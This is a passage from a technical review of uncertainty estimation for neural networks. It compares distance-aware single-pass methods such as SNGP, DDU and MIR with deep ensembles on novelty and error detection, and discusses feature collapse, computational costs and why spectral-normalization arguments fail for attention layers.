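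Their more persuasive argument is for moderation. They call strict preservation impossible, because networks reduce the number of dimensions, and probably undesirable too, so they aim instead to avoid the opposite extreme. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger logits, so unrestricted training stretches the features along the few directions that separate the classes and leaves them insensitive to everything else. A loose bound limits this stretching without requiring the features to follow pixel distance closely. It can also be applied without knowing which changes matter. This is useful for data such as DNA sequences, where nobody has a good list of harmless alterations.

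When the harmless changes can be listed, teaching the network to ignore them seems to work better than spectral normalization. Liu and colleagues combined their methods with AugMix, which trains the network on mixtures of distorted copies of each image. In a network with a Gaussian process output layer, trained on CIFAR-10, AugMix raised the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images from 0.902 to 0.927, and for detecting images of house numbers from 0.964 to 0.978. Adding spectral normalization instead of AugMix improved neither score.

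Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that augmentation improves distance awareness. But AugMix helped an ordinary softmax network about as much, raising its score from 0.893 to 0.923 on CIFAR-100 images, so the gain may come from better features in general. AugMix made no difference when the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and the novel images came from CIFAR-10.

### When a network ignores too much

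Networks also learn to ignore differences that do matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated this with an invertible network that was about as accurate on ImageNet as a ResNet-18. Its output has as many numbers as its input. The first 1,000 are the logits, and the classifier ignores the rest. To construct an image that exposes what the classifier ignores, they did the following:

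1. Pass two images, A and B, through the network.
2. Combine A's logits with B's ignored numbers.
3. Run the network backwards to turn this combination into an image.

The resulting image looks like B but has exactly the same logits as A. Softmax confidence, entropy and every other score that uses only the logits are therefore the same for both. An ordinary ResNet-152 had the same weakness, although the researchers had to search for the images and could match the logits only approximately. Because the images were constructed, they show that a network can be insensitive to such differences but don't measure how often this happens in use.

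In the invertible network, the information missing from the logits was still in the outputs that the classifier ignored. On handwritten digits, a second classifier that used only those outputs was more accurate than the original. Invertibility thus prevents feature collapse in the full output, but it does not help a score computed only from the logits.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, which does not distinguish irrelevant differences from redundant ones. They added a single pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that revealed the digit. A ResNet made no errors on such images, but its error rate was 73.8% when they removed the pixel. When a background texture revealed the digit instead, and the test images paired textures with digits at random, the error rate was 87.8%. The network had learned to make little use of the digit's shape, so it would probably treat an unknown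 symbol on a familiar texture as similar to its training images.

Their remedy is to train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and to train the network to make that classifier fail. This pushes information about the label into the logits. In the invertible network, it cut the error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel test and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture test. The method preserves only information about the known labels, so the logits can still fail to reflect other kinds of novelty.

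An upper limit on sensitivity can make the problem worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to resist all pixel changes up to a fixed size were more likely than ordinary ones to keep the same answer when a change altered the true label. In the row of pixels, a classifier that keeps the same answer under every change of up to 1 unit must give the two-pixel and three-pixel bars the same label.

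### Does stronger regularization improve uncertainty?

If preserving distances made uncertainty estimates good, a stronger distance constraint should make them better, at least up to a point. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) trained four methods on MNIST with various regularization strengths and tested them on digits rotated by 0 to 180 degrees. Three of the methods, DUQ, DDU and SNGP, constrain distances. The fourth, MIR, requires the features to contain enough information to reconstruct the input.

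The experiments measured how well each uncertainty score ranked right predictions ahead of wrong ones, and correlated the result with regularization strength. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the relation is to a straight line, and Spearman's measures only whether the two quantities rise together.

| Method | Regularization | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Gradient penalty | −0.83 | −0.83 |
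| DDU | Spectral normalization | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| SNGP | Spectral normalization | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MIR | Reconstruction | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Only MIR shows a clear positive correlation between regularization strength and the quality of uncertainty estimates. For DUQ, a stronger penalty was correlated with worse uncertainty estimates. The correlations for DDU and SNGP have opposite signs, so tightening the same constraint was associated with better results for one method and worse results for the other. It is unclear which method improved, because a smaller parameter means stronger regularization for both, and the paper does not make clear whether the correlations use the parameter or the strength.

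Postels and colleagues suggest that the cause is Euclidean distance, which means little for images, but they did not test another distance. The network's design is another possible explanation. It was a plain multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers, which normally has no residual connections. Without them, spectral normalization limits only how much the network stretches distances between inputs. The experiment is therefore a weak test of distance preservation for DDU and SNGP. Rotation also makes some labels questionable. A 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9, and the test counts the answer "9" as an error that the model should have been unsure about.

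*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) separates the effects of residual connections and spectral normalization by comparing a ResNet-18 with neither, with residual connections only, and with both. On a toy task with two blobs, these constraints reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Spectral normalization had no effect when its bound was loose, and the bounds that worked best on validation data, 4 and 5, were loose.

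On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the constrained networks were sometimes better at detecting novel images. On CIFAR-100 and on Camelyon, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, they were not significantly better. The researchers also trained networks on grey digits and tested them on coloured ones, which they made by setting one of the three colour channels to zero. The shapes were unchanged, but the constrained networks classified the coloured digits less accurately than unconstrained networks did.

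Keeping colour information in the features made the network worse at a task that didn't require it. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features such as colour introduce spurious correlations. That cannot be quite right here, because every training digit was grey, so colour could not correlate with any label. More likely, colour moved the features into a region where the output layer had no training.

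Other design choices had larger effects. The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-100, averaged over five novel datasets. NatPN, a successor to PostNet, fits one flow to the features of all classes together.

| Change | DUE | NatPN |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 | 0.817 → 0.902 | 0.769 → 0.891 |
| Swin transformer instead of ResNet-18 | 0.880 → 0.899 | 0.818 → 0.902 |
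| Training the feature extractor with the output layer instead of freezing it | 0.748 → 0.747 | 0.535 → 0.639 |
| Choice among five kernels | 0.757 to 0.762 | Not applicable |

Pretraining on varied images helped most for both methods, and the choice of kernel hardly mattered. NatPN reached 0.858 without pretraining, well above the 0.769 it reached after pretraining on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy. This is consistent with cross-entropy discarding useful differences before NatPN's own training began. However, the network without pretraining was trained jointly for 200 epochs instead of the default 20, which may explain some of the gap.

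Charpentier and colleagues count celebrity portraits, one of the five datasets, as novel. That choice is debatable, because CIFAR-100 has classes for men, women, boys, girls and babies. With a ResNet-18, NatPN's AUROC for the portraits was only 0.289, so it tended to rank them as more familiar than the network's own test images.

### Keeping information without fixing a distance

Three other approaches give the network a second task that it can't do if it discards too much.

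MIR adds a decoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the input from the features. Training minimizes the cross-entropy plus a chosen multiple of the reconstruction error. After training, MIR fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, as DDU does, and uses the overall density as its score. It works with any architecture and needs little extra computation.

A common measure of reconstruction error is the squared difference between pixels, which is Euclidean distance again, although Postels and colleagues count it as an advantage that reconstruction doesn't depend on a distance between inputs. If all pixels count equally, a detail that covers 10 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image contributes under 1% of the terms in the error.

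The decoder also reconstructs only training images, so the features need to record only what varies among them. In the earlier two-class example, where the classes differ in x₁ but not in x₂, the variance of x₂ is 1. Discarding x₂ therefore adds 1 to the average squared error, because the decoder's best guess is the mean. If the variance of x₂ were 0.01, discarding it would add only 0.01, even though the novel point (0, 4) would still be four units from the first class mean. Discarding a property that never varies adds no error. If all the training digits are grey, the decoder can produce grey without any information about colour.

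Charpentier and colleagues' experiments fit this reasoning. On their toy task, an extractor trained with reconstruction still collapsed two dimensions into one. Reconstruction improved novelty detection somewhat on MNIST but not on more complex images, and the reconstructed CIFAR images lacked fine detail. The positive correlation for MIR is compatible with these results because it came from MNIST and concerned error detection rather than novelty detection.

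Contrastive training uses a different second task. It makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring, and trains the network to match each copy to its partner among the copies of many other images in the batch. Some of those images belong to the same class, so the network needs features that distinguish images within a class. The task works best with very large batches, which take a lot of memory and computation.

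DCU, a method from 2020, trains a network this way first, then adds classification, and finally fits a Gaussian to each class. Postels and colleagues compared it with the other methods, using networks trained on CIFAR-10. These are the AUROCs for novelty detection:

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.726 |
| DDU | 0.663 | 0.638 | 0.737 |
| MIR | 0.916 | 0.840 | 0.752 |
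| DCU | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.725 |

DCU was clearly best on the first two datasets, probably partly because it was also the most accurate classifier. DDU's result for house numbers is far below the 0.979 that Mukhoti and colleagues reported, perhaps because Postels and colleagues chose the regularization strength by validation loss.

STL-10 contains mostly the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10, photographed for another collection, and DCU had no advantage on it. Contrastive training teaches a network to ignore whatever the alterations change, so recolouring images during training, for example, makes it harder to detect a camera with a faulty colour balance. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which differences could never be a reason to defer.

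The third approach takes its second task from a network that has seen much more varied data. Yang and colleagues designed it for models trained on a single kind of image, which tend to lose the features that identify that kind. Their teacher-guided training has four steps:

1. Pass each training image through a frozen DINOv2, the teacher.
2. Remove the directions that separate the training classes from the teacher's features.
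3. Train the smaller network, the student, to classify the image and, through an extra output layer, to predict what remains of the teacher's features.
4. Discard the teacher and the extra layer, so that a prediction needs only the student.

Removing the class directions leaves the classes to cross-entropy, so the teacher's signal complements it. On eight datasets, each limited to one kind of image, the method reduced false alarms by 11 to 13 percentage points for three distance-based scores when the threshold was set to catch 95% of images from other domains. The effective rank of the features rose in 39 of 40 train-test splits, for example from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon tissue.

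The teacher's features are not enough on their own. They gave a false alarm rate of 1.09% for images from other domains but 81.21% for new classes within the same domain. They distinguish tissue from house numbers almost perfectly, but they distinguish types of tissue poorly. A student that is also trained to classify tissue types learns some of these finer distinctions, but a new type may differ in a way that neither the labels nor the teacher's features capture.

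The student has the same limitation as MIR because it learns from the teacher only on training images. If some part of the teacher's features is the same for every tissue slide, the student can predict it with a constant. The improvements suggest that enough of the useful directions vary within a domain for the student to learn them, but it still detects other domains less well than the teacher does. Running the teacher alongside the classifier would avoid this gap but require a forward pass through a second network.

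### Keeping a difference without flagging it

A feature extractor can keep a difference without that difference raising the score. Suppose the training data contain the two-pixel bar at every position. The shifted bar is then at distance 0 from its nearest training row, while the three-pixel bar is still at distance 1. A nearest-neighbour score now ranks the two correctly, even though the features record the position exactly.

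This requires training data that cover the harmless variation. The bar's seven positions, ten backgrounds and ten levels of brightness give 700 combinations. A network that ignores all three properties could learn from a single example. Augmentation can supply many of the missing combinations, but only for the kinds of change that someone thought to include.

If the network keeps a harmless difference that the training data do not cover, as with the coloured digits, the system defers unnecessary cases to a human. The operator will notice the extra work and can add examples or adjust the score. But if the network discards a difference that matters, the system acts on the case without warning, and adjusting the score cannot recover the information.

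That is a reason to err on the side of keeping more information, although irrelevant information can also make novel inputs harder to detect, as it did in Li and colleagues' ImageNet tests.

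## Do single-pass estimators match deep ensembles?

The best single-pass estimators detect novel images about as well as an ensemble of five networks, but most are worse than an ensemble at detecting their own errors. SNGP comes closest to matching an ensemble on both tasks. The ranking depends on the dataset, the tuning and the score calculated from the ensemble.

### Novelty detection

Mukhoti and colleagues compared DDU, their feature-density method, with ensembles of five networks. The table gives AUROCs for wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs. An ensemble's uncertainty score can be either the entropy of its averaged prediction or the disagreement between its members.

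| Method | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 96.0% | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 96.0% | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble, entropy | 96.6% | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 96.6% | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

DDU and the ensemble perform about equally well on house numbers, where the gap between their best scores is smaller than either's standard deviation. The ensemble does better on CIFAR-100, and DDU does slightly better on Tiny ImageNet. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-100 instead, the two detected novel images from Tiny ImageNet about equally well, with scores of 0.831 for DDU and 0.830 for the ensemble. But the ensemble classified 82.8% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, compared with 81.0% for DDU, and had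 a lower calibration error (0.033 compared with 0.041).

DDU and the deep ensemble were also close in active learning on ordinary handwritten digits. DDU needed 160 labelled examples to reach 90% accuracy. An ensemble of three networks needed 155 when it chose examples by disagreement and 185 when it chose them by entropy. A softmax network needed 245.

The architecture mattered more on ImageNet. The novel images came from ImageNet-O, a set of pictures chosen because they show objects outside a ResNet-50's training classes that the network had still classified with high confidence.

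| Network | Softmax entropy | DDU | Ensemble of three, entropy | Ensemble of three, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.507 | 0.594 | 0.512 | 0.555 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 0.504 | 0.632 | 0.518 | 0.580 |
| VGG-16 | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.519 | 0.566 |

DDU beat the ensemble with both ResNets but lost with VGG-16, which has no residual connections. Mukhoti and colleagues see this as support for constraining the feature extractor. However, the way the images were selected directly disadvantages softmax confidence, and probably ensembles of similar networks too, so DDU's lead may not extend to unknown objects in general. None of these scores would be reliable enough to use alone.

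### SNGP against ensembles, and ensembles of SNGPs

SNGP's developers used the same wide ResNet design on CIFAR-10 but found that SNGP outperformed the ensemble. With house numbers as the novel images, they report an AUROC of 0.960 for SNGP and 0.947 for an ensemble of ten networks, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues measured 0.940 for SNGP and 0.977 for their ensemble.

The two groups' single softmax networks had almost identical AUROCs, 0.946 and 0.944. Ensembling raised the AUROC by only 0.001 in one study and by 0.033 in the other, even though the study with the smaller gain used twice as many networks. The SNGP study scored images by the highest probability, Mukhoti and colleagues scored them by entropy, and the two groups trained their networks separately. Neither study shows which of these differences caused the gains to differ.

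SNGP's developers also built ensembles of SNGPs. The first six rows below are AUROCs for novelty detection (higher is better), and the last three are calibration errors on corrupted images (lower is better).

| Test | SNGP | Ordinary ensemble | Ensemble of SNGPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.902 | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.846 | 0.812 | 0.838 |
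| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.798 | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| Requests to a digital assistant | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.973 |
| Known bacteria, unknown bacteria | 0.672 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| Calibration, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.042 |
| Calibration, corrupted CIFAR-100 | 0.060 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| Calibration, corrupted ImageNet | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.050 |

A single SNGP did better than the ordinary ensemble when the novel images were house numbers, which look very different from the training images, but the ensemble did better when they came from the other CIFAR dataset and resembled the training images. The two performed similarly on the bacteria test and on the assistant test, in which BERT, a small language model, was trained on requests for 150 services and tested on requests outside all of them.

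The ensemble was more accurate in all of these tests. On ImageNet, it classified 77.9% of clean images and 44.9% of corrupted ones correctly, compared with 76.1% and 41.1% for SNGP. SNGP can match an ensemble's calibration while making more mistakes, because it can lower its confidence to fit its accuracy.

Combining ensembling with SNGP usually improved novelty detection, which suggests that they correct different weaknesses. Ensembling averages over several feature extractors, while SNGP changes how each output layer responds to distance. The combination may not need spectral normalization. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble whose members had the Gaussian process layer but no spectral normalization scored 0.970 on house numbers and 0.920 on CIFAR-100, about the same as the ensemble of full SNGPs.

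Ensembling can also worsen the calibration of a well-calibrated model. On clean ImageNet images, the calibration error rose from 0.013 for one SNGP to 0.039 for the ensemble, and on known bacteria it rose from 0.019 to 0.049. Averaging probably causes this by lowering confidence where the members disagree while raising accuracy. If the members' confidence already matched their accuracy, the ensemble becomes underconfident. Rescaling the averaged predictions using held-out data might correct this.

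### Error detection under corruption

Postels and colleagues tested how well each score ranks wrong predictions above right ones as the images get worse. They applied 15 kinds of artificial corruption, each at five strengths, to the CIFAR test sets and to Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. They also generated driving scenes in the CARLA simulator, trained on midday scenes, and then gradually lowered the sun and added rain. In the Cityscapes and CARLA tests, the network labels every pixel, and each label counts as a separate prediction.

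The comparison includes MC dropout, which is similar to ensembling but takes less compute. It switches off random units of one network at prediction time and averages the predictions from several passes. The table gives AUROCs for error detection, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
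| MC dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

The ensemble beat every single-pass estimator in all four tests, but SNGP was only 0.002 behind on Cityscapes and 0.010 behind on the driving scenes. DDU was far behind on both CIFAR datasets and fell below chance on the driving scenes.

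Postels and colleagues say that SNGP consistently outperforms softmax entropy, but in their own driving results SNGP scored 0.853 and softmax entropy 0.854. Their second measure tracks accuracy as the system accepts more of the uncertain predictions, and it is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. On the driving scenes, softmax entropy had the highest value at 0.818, followed by SNGP at 0.813 and the ensemble at 0.812, while DDU scored −0.038. The extra methods therefore brought little or no improvement on the most realistic of the four tests.

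### Why the two kinds of test disagree

A density or distance score measures how unusual an input's features are, including in ways that have nothing to do with its class. In the two-class example, where the classes differ only in x₁, about 2.3% of familiar inputs are misclassified. If the features are both coordinates, distance to the nearest class mean detects these errors with an AUROC of about 0.82, compared with about 0.96 for softmax confidence. The distance score does worse because a large x₂ raises it without making an error more likely. With 100 such irrelevant coordinates, its AUROC would fall to about 0.54.

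Those same coordinates can help detect novel inputs. The novel point (0, 4) differs from the first class only in x₂, so distance detects it and softmax confidence does not. Changing the test from detecting novelty to detecting errors can therefore reverse the ranking, even with the same networks and scores.

Poor tuning might also explain DDU's results, since Postels and colleagues' version was weak at detecting house numbers too. DCU, the contrastive method, also uses a feature density and detected house numbers almost perfectly in the same study, but its AUROC for errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 was 0.794, only slightly above softmax entropy and well below SNGP and the ensemble. DCU is therefore better evidence than DDU that good novelty detection does not guarantee good error detection.

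Irrelevant variation can push an AUROC towards 0.5 but doesn't explain a value below it. DDU's 0.467 means that misclassified pixels tended to have slightly higher feature density than correctly classified ones. This could happen if dim light made large, easy areas such as the road look unfamiliar while most errors occurred on objects with ordinary features. The study does not isolate the cause.

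The comparison is also slightly unfair to DDU, because it scores only DDU's feature density and not its softmax entropy. A system that used both would probably detect errors better.

### Nineteen methods on one benchmark

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* compares 19 methods on 13 tasks using ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and no method was best on every task. For ImageNet, every method trained a pretrained ResNet-50 for 50 more epochs.

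The benchmark tested novelty detection by mixing ordinary ImageNet images with mildly corrupted ones. DDU did worst, with an AUROC of 0.675, although Mukhoti and colleagues had found that it detected corruption on CIFAR-10 better than the other single-pass methods. The Mahalanobis score did best on ImageNet, but it was the only method tuned on the same corruptions at the same strength as in the test. Its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one level stronger, so the advantage depended on that tuning.

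The differences in error detection were much smaller. Most methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of an ordinary softmax network's. Two evidential methods, one of them PostNet, did considerably better, but they classified less accurately, and their advantage disappeared in comparisons restricted to models with similar accuracy. When each model could decline its most uncertain cases, only a few methods had higher average accuracy than the softmax network. This agrees with Hofman and colleagues' results for avoiding errors.

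The benchmark gives an advantage to ensembles and other methods that produce several predictions, because for each task it reports the best result from 14 ways of turning those predictions into a single score. DDU and the Mahalanobis method had only one score each. Someone who has to choose a score before knowing the task might get worse results from an ensemble than the benchmark reports.

Results on CIFAR-10 did not predict results on ImageNet well. On nine of the 13 tasks, the correlation between the methods' rankings on the two datasets was 0.5 or lower. Error detection on ImageNet remained almost as good when corruption reduced accuracy to below 25%, but on CIFAR-10 it got worse as accuracy fell. The advantage of ensembles in Postels and colleagues' CIFAR tests may therefore be smaller in networks trained on more varied images. The benchmark used a different architecture for CIFAR-10,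 without the same pretraining, so dataset size may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Measuring distance awareness directly

These benchmarks test what an uncertainty score is useful for, without checking whether it actually rises with distance. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, propose a direct measure called sampled distance-awareness. It is the share of test points x for which

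∇u(x) · (x − t) ≥ 0

where u is the uncertainty, ∇u is the direction in which it rises fastest, and t is the nearest training point. The product is positive when moving away from t increases the uncertainty. A score whose gradient points in random directions would satisfy the condition about half the time.

In their 2026 follow-up, Ataei and colleagues used this measure to test a correction to their spline-based error bounds. On a two-dimensional problem and a set of face images with 100 dimensions, the correction raised the share from about 85% to 98–99%, matching a Gaussian process. They state that deep ensembles are not reliably distance-aware far from the training data. The earlier paper reports that its spline-based method runs about four times as fast as an ensemble of spline networks.

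The measure complements AUROC because it needs no particular set of novel inputs. However, a constant uncertainty score has zero gradient, so it would satisfy the condition everywhere and score 100%. The measure also uses ordinary distance between inputs, which can be misleading for images. It doesn't test whether uncertain predictions are wrong, so an ensemble could score poorly on it and still be better at detecting errors.

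### Does an ensemble add more than a larger network?

An ensemble's advantage may come from its members' disagreement or simply from having a better predictor. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tried to separate these explanations. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities, which gives

ensemble uncertainty = average member uncertainty + disagreement

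where the disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. Suppose two networks give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their own uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, an average of 0.34. The averaged prediction, 0.7, has an uncertainty of 0.42, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.08.

Disagreement also measures how much the ensemble improves on its networks' average Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. If the first class is correct, the two networks have Brier scores of 0.02 and 0.50, an average of 0.26. The ensemble's score is 0.18, exactly 0.08 lower.

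Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. As expected, the members disagreed more on shifted images, such as corrupted photographs or photographs of the same classes from another source. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and shifted images. The extra disagreement therefore added little information about the shift beyond what the members' own uncertainties contained.

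They then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider ResNet. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer, shifted test set with the same classes. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set.

Finally, they compared performance on familiar and shifted data for a large collection of networks. Single networks followed a regular pattern: those that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data. Ensembles followed the same pattern, including those that mixed architectures. An ensemble's better results on shifted images were therefore about what one would expect from a single network equally good on familiar images.

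This is good evidence about shifts that keep the same classes but weak evidence about unknown classes, which Abe and colleagues did not test. Mukhoti and colleagues' ImageNet-O results suggest that disagreement can matter more for unknown classes. With the Wide ResNet-50, a single network's softmax entropy was no better than chance, at 0.504, but disagreement between three networks reached 0.580. The gain is small, and the unusual selection of the images may have contributed to it.

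Abe and colleagues control for the average uncertainty of the ensemble's members, which, like their disagreement, is computed from the whole ensemble. A single network's uncertainty on a novel input can vary greatly between training runs, as in Mukhoti and colleagues' one-dimensional example, and averaging reduces this variation. An ensemble could therefore give a more reliable score than a single network even if disagreement added nothing.

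*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* gives another reason to be cautious about treating disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. On ImageNet, aleatoric and epistemic scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method whose uncertainty could be split into the two, including deep ensembles. Some correlation is natural, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but this accounts for an estimated 0.45 at most. A high epistemic score from an ensemble can therefore mean only that the image is ambiguous.

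Abe and colleagues still consider ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, because training a single larger network to perform as well is not always easy.

### Cheaper ensembles

Several methods imitate an ensemble while sharing most of the network. They save different things:

- MC dropout trains and stores one network but needs several forward passes. It had the best AUROC for errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 in Postels and colleagues' tests, but it was below softmax entropy on the simulated driving scenes.
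- BatchEnsemble gives all members the same large weight matrices and multiplies them by a small set of factors specific to each member. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five members need about 1.01 million weights instead of 5 million. Each member still needs its own calculation at prediction time.
- MIMO trains several subnetworks inside one network, which takes several inputs and gives several predictions at once. At prediction time, it receives copies of the same input, so one pass gives all the predictions.
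- A shallow ensemble has one feature extractor and several output layers, so it needs only one pass through the expensive part of the network.

When Abe and colleagues repeated their robustness test with the first three methods, none did better on shifted data than you would expect from its performance on familiar data.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, the shallow ensemble detected corrupted ImageNet images better than any other method that produces a distribution of predictions, including full deep ensembles. But this result depended on choosing the best of the 14 scores. With the standard measure of disagreement, its performance fell to the level of an ordinary softmax network. Its calibration improved on corrupted ImageNet images but got considerably worse on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

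A shallow ensemble cannot overcome feature collapse because all its output layers receive the same features. If the feature extractor in the two-class example discards x₂, every output layer makes the same prediction at (0, 4) as at (0, 0), so the layers disagree equally at both points. In a full ensemble, one member might keep some of x₂ while another discards it, so the ensemble has a chance of detecting that (0, 4) is novel.

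### What the methods cost

The resources an ensemble needs grow in proportion to the number of networks. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) reports that the original work on deep ensembles tested up to 15 networks and found little improvement beyond ten.

The members of a deep ensemble are independent, so they can train and run at the same time on separate processors. The ensemble can then return a prediction almost as quickly as one network, but it needs several times the hardware. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the trade-off as slow training if the members run in sequence, or high memory use if they run together.

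These are rough resource requirements for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes. The last column gives the number of multiplications relative to one forward pass.

| Method | Networks trained | Numbers stored | Computation per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1 | 26 million | 1 |
| SNGP, one shared matrix | 1 | 28 million | About 1 |
| Mahalanobis, one shared matrix | 1 | 32 million | About 1 |
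| DDU, one matrix per class | 1 | 4,200 million | About 2 |
| MC dropout, ten passes | 1 | 26 million | 10 |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 128 million | 5 |

SNGP adds very little overhead. DDU needs about 33 times as much storage as an ensemble of five because it stores a separate covariance matrix for each class. On CIFAR-10, however, with ten classes and 640 features, these matrices contain only about 4 million numbers, compared with about 36 million in the wide ResNet.

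Because of its gradient penalty, DUQ takes about as much computation to train as an ensemble of five networks, so its single pass saves computation only at prediction time.

Whether time, memory or total compute matters most depends on the application. A microscope that classifies samples overnight may be able to run five networks in sequence, while a phone may not have enough memory to hold them. In a system that processes millions of cases a day, every extra forward pass adds to the operating cost, so a single-pass method can save far more over its lifetime than it costs to develop.

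The main comparisons of single-pass methods and ensembles use the same network architecture for every method, so the ensemble uses several times as much computation. They show what a user loses by running one network instead of five or ten. Finding the best use of a fixed amount of computation would require comparing the ensemble with a single-pass estimator on a larger network that uses as much computation as all the ensemble's members together. Abe and colleagues' results suggest that the larger network could recover much of the ensemble's advantage in accuracy and in calibration on shifted data, but they do not show whether its features would also be better at revealing unknown classes.

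## What changes with large pretrained models?

Most of the methods so far assume that one known training set shaped the features and that the network is convolutional with residual connections. Large pretrained models violate both assumptions. Distance scores can still detect novel inputs from their features, but the results often depend more on the pretraining than on the choice of score. The argument that spectral normalization prevents feature collapse also fails for transformers, which almost all large language models and many vision models use.

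### Distance from which data?

A developer usually takes a model pretrained on a broad dataset, such as text or images from the internet, and fine-tunes it by training it further on a much smaller dataset for one task. "The training data" could then mean either dataset. The developer often doesn't know what the pretraining data contained, so a practical score measures an input's distance from a reference set, usually the fine-tuning data.

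Suppose a model pretrained on internet photographs has been fine-tuned on tissue slides. A photo of a dog is far from the slides but resembles the pretraining images, so the features probably describe it well and a distance score should flag it easily. A slide with a staining fault that appears in neither dataset is harder to flag, because neither round of training required features that respond to the fault. The slide may therefore get the same features as an ordinary one.

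Benchmarks can hide this difference. Researchers often call an object novel because it lies outside the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, but many vision models also trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes. Such a model may have learned to recognize the object during pretraining. In that case, a good result shows that the score can separate the reference set from other things the model trained on, which is useful but easier than detecting something absent from all of its training data.

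### Why the residual-block argument fails for attention

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each one as a vector. An attention layer gives each token a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, multiplied by a learned value matrix. To compute the weights, the layer multiplies each vector by two other learned matrices to get a query and a key, then applies a softmax to the dot products of the receiving token's query with every token's key.

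Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that no finite number limits how much this operation can stretch distances. The proof is simplest when each token is a single number and all the learned weights are 1:

1. Set the first token to 0. Its dot product with every token is 0, so all the weights are equal and the layer returns the plain average for that token.
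2. Move the first token slightly away from 0. The weights shift towards tokens with the same sign, and they shift faster if the tokens are more spread out. With N tokens, the first output changes at a rate equal to the variance of the tokens plus 1/N.
3. The variance has no upper limit, so the rate has none either.

For the tokens 0, s and −s, the rate is (2s² + 1)/3. This is 1 when s is 1, 67 when s is 10, and 6,667 when s is 100.

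The guarantee for residual blocks applies only if the branch multiplies every distance by at most some factor below 1. Spectral normalization can limit the norms of the learned matrices but not the spread of the tokens. In the next example, the query and key weights are 1 and the value weight is −0.5, so every matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
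|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Input B | 5 | 10 | −10 |
| Attention branch for A | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Attention branch for B | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Input plus branch, for both A and B | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The inputs are five units apart, but the block's outputs match to ten decimal places, so features can collapse in a single block even when it satisfies the usual constraint.

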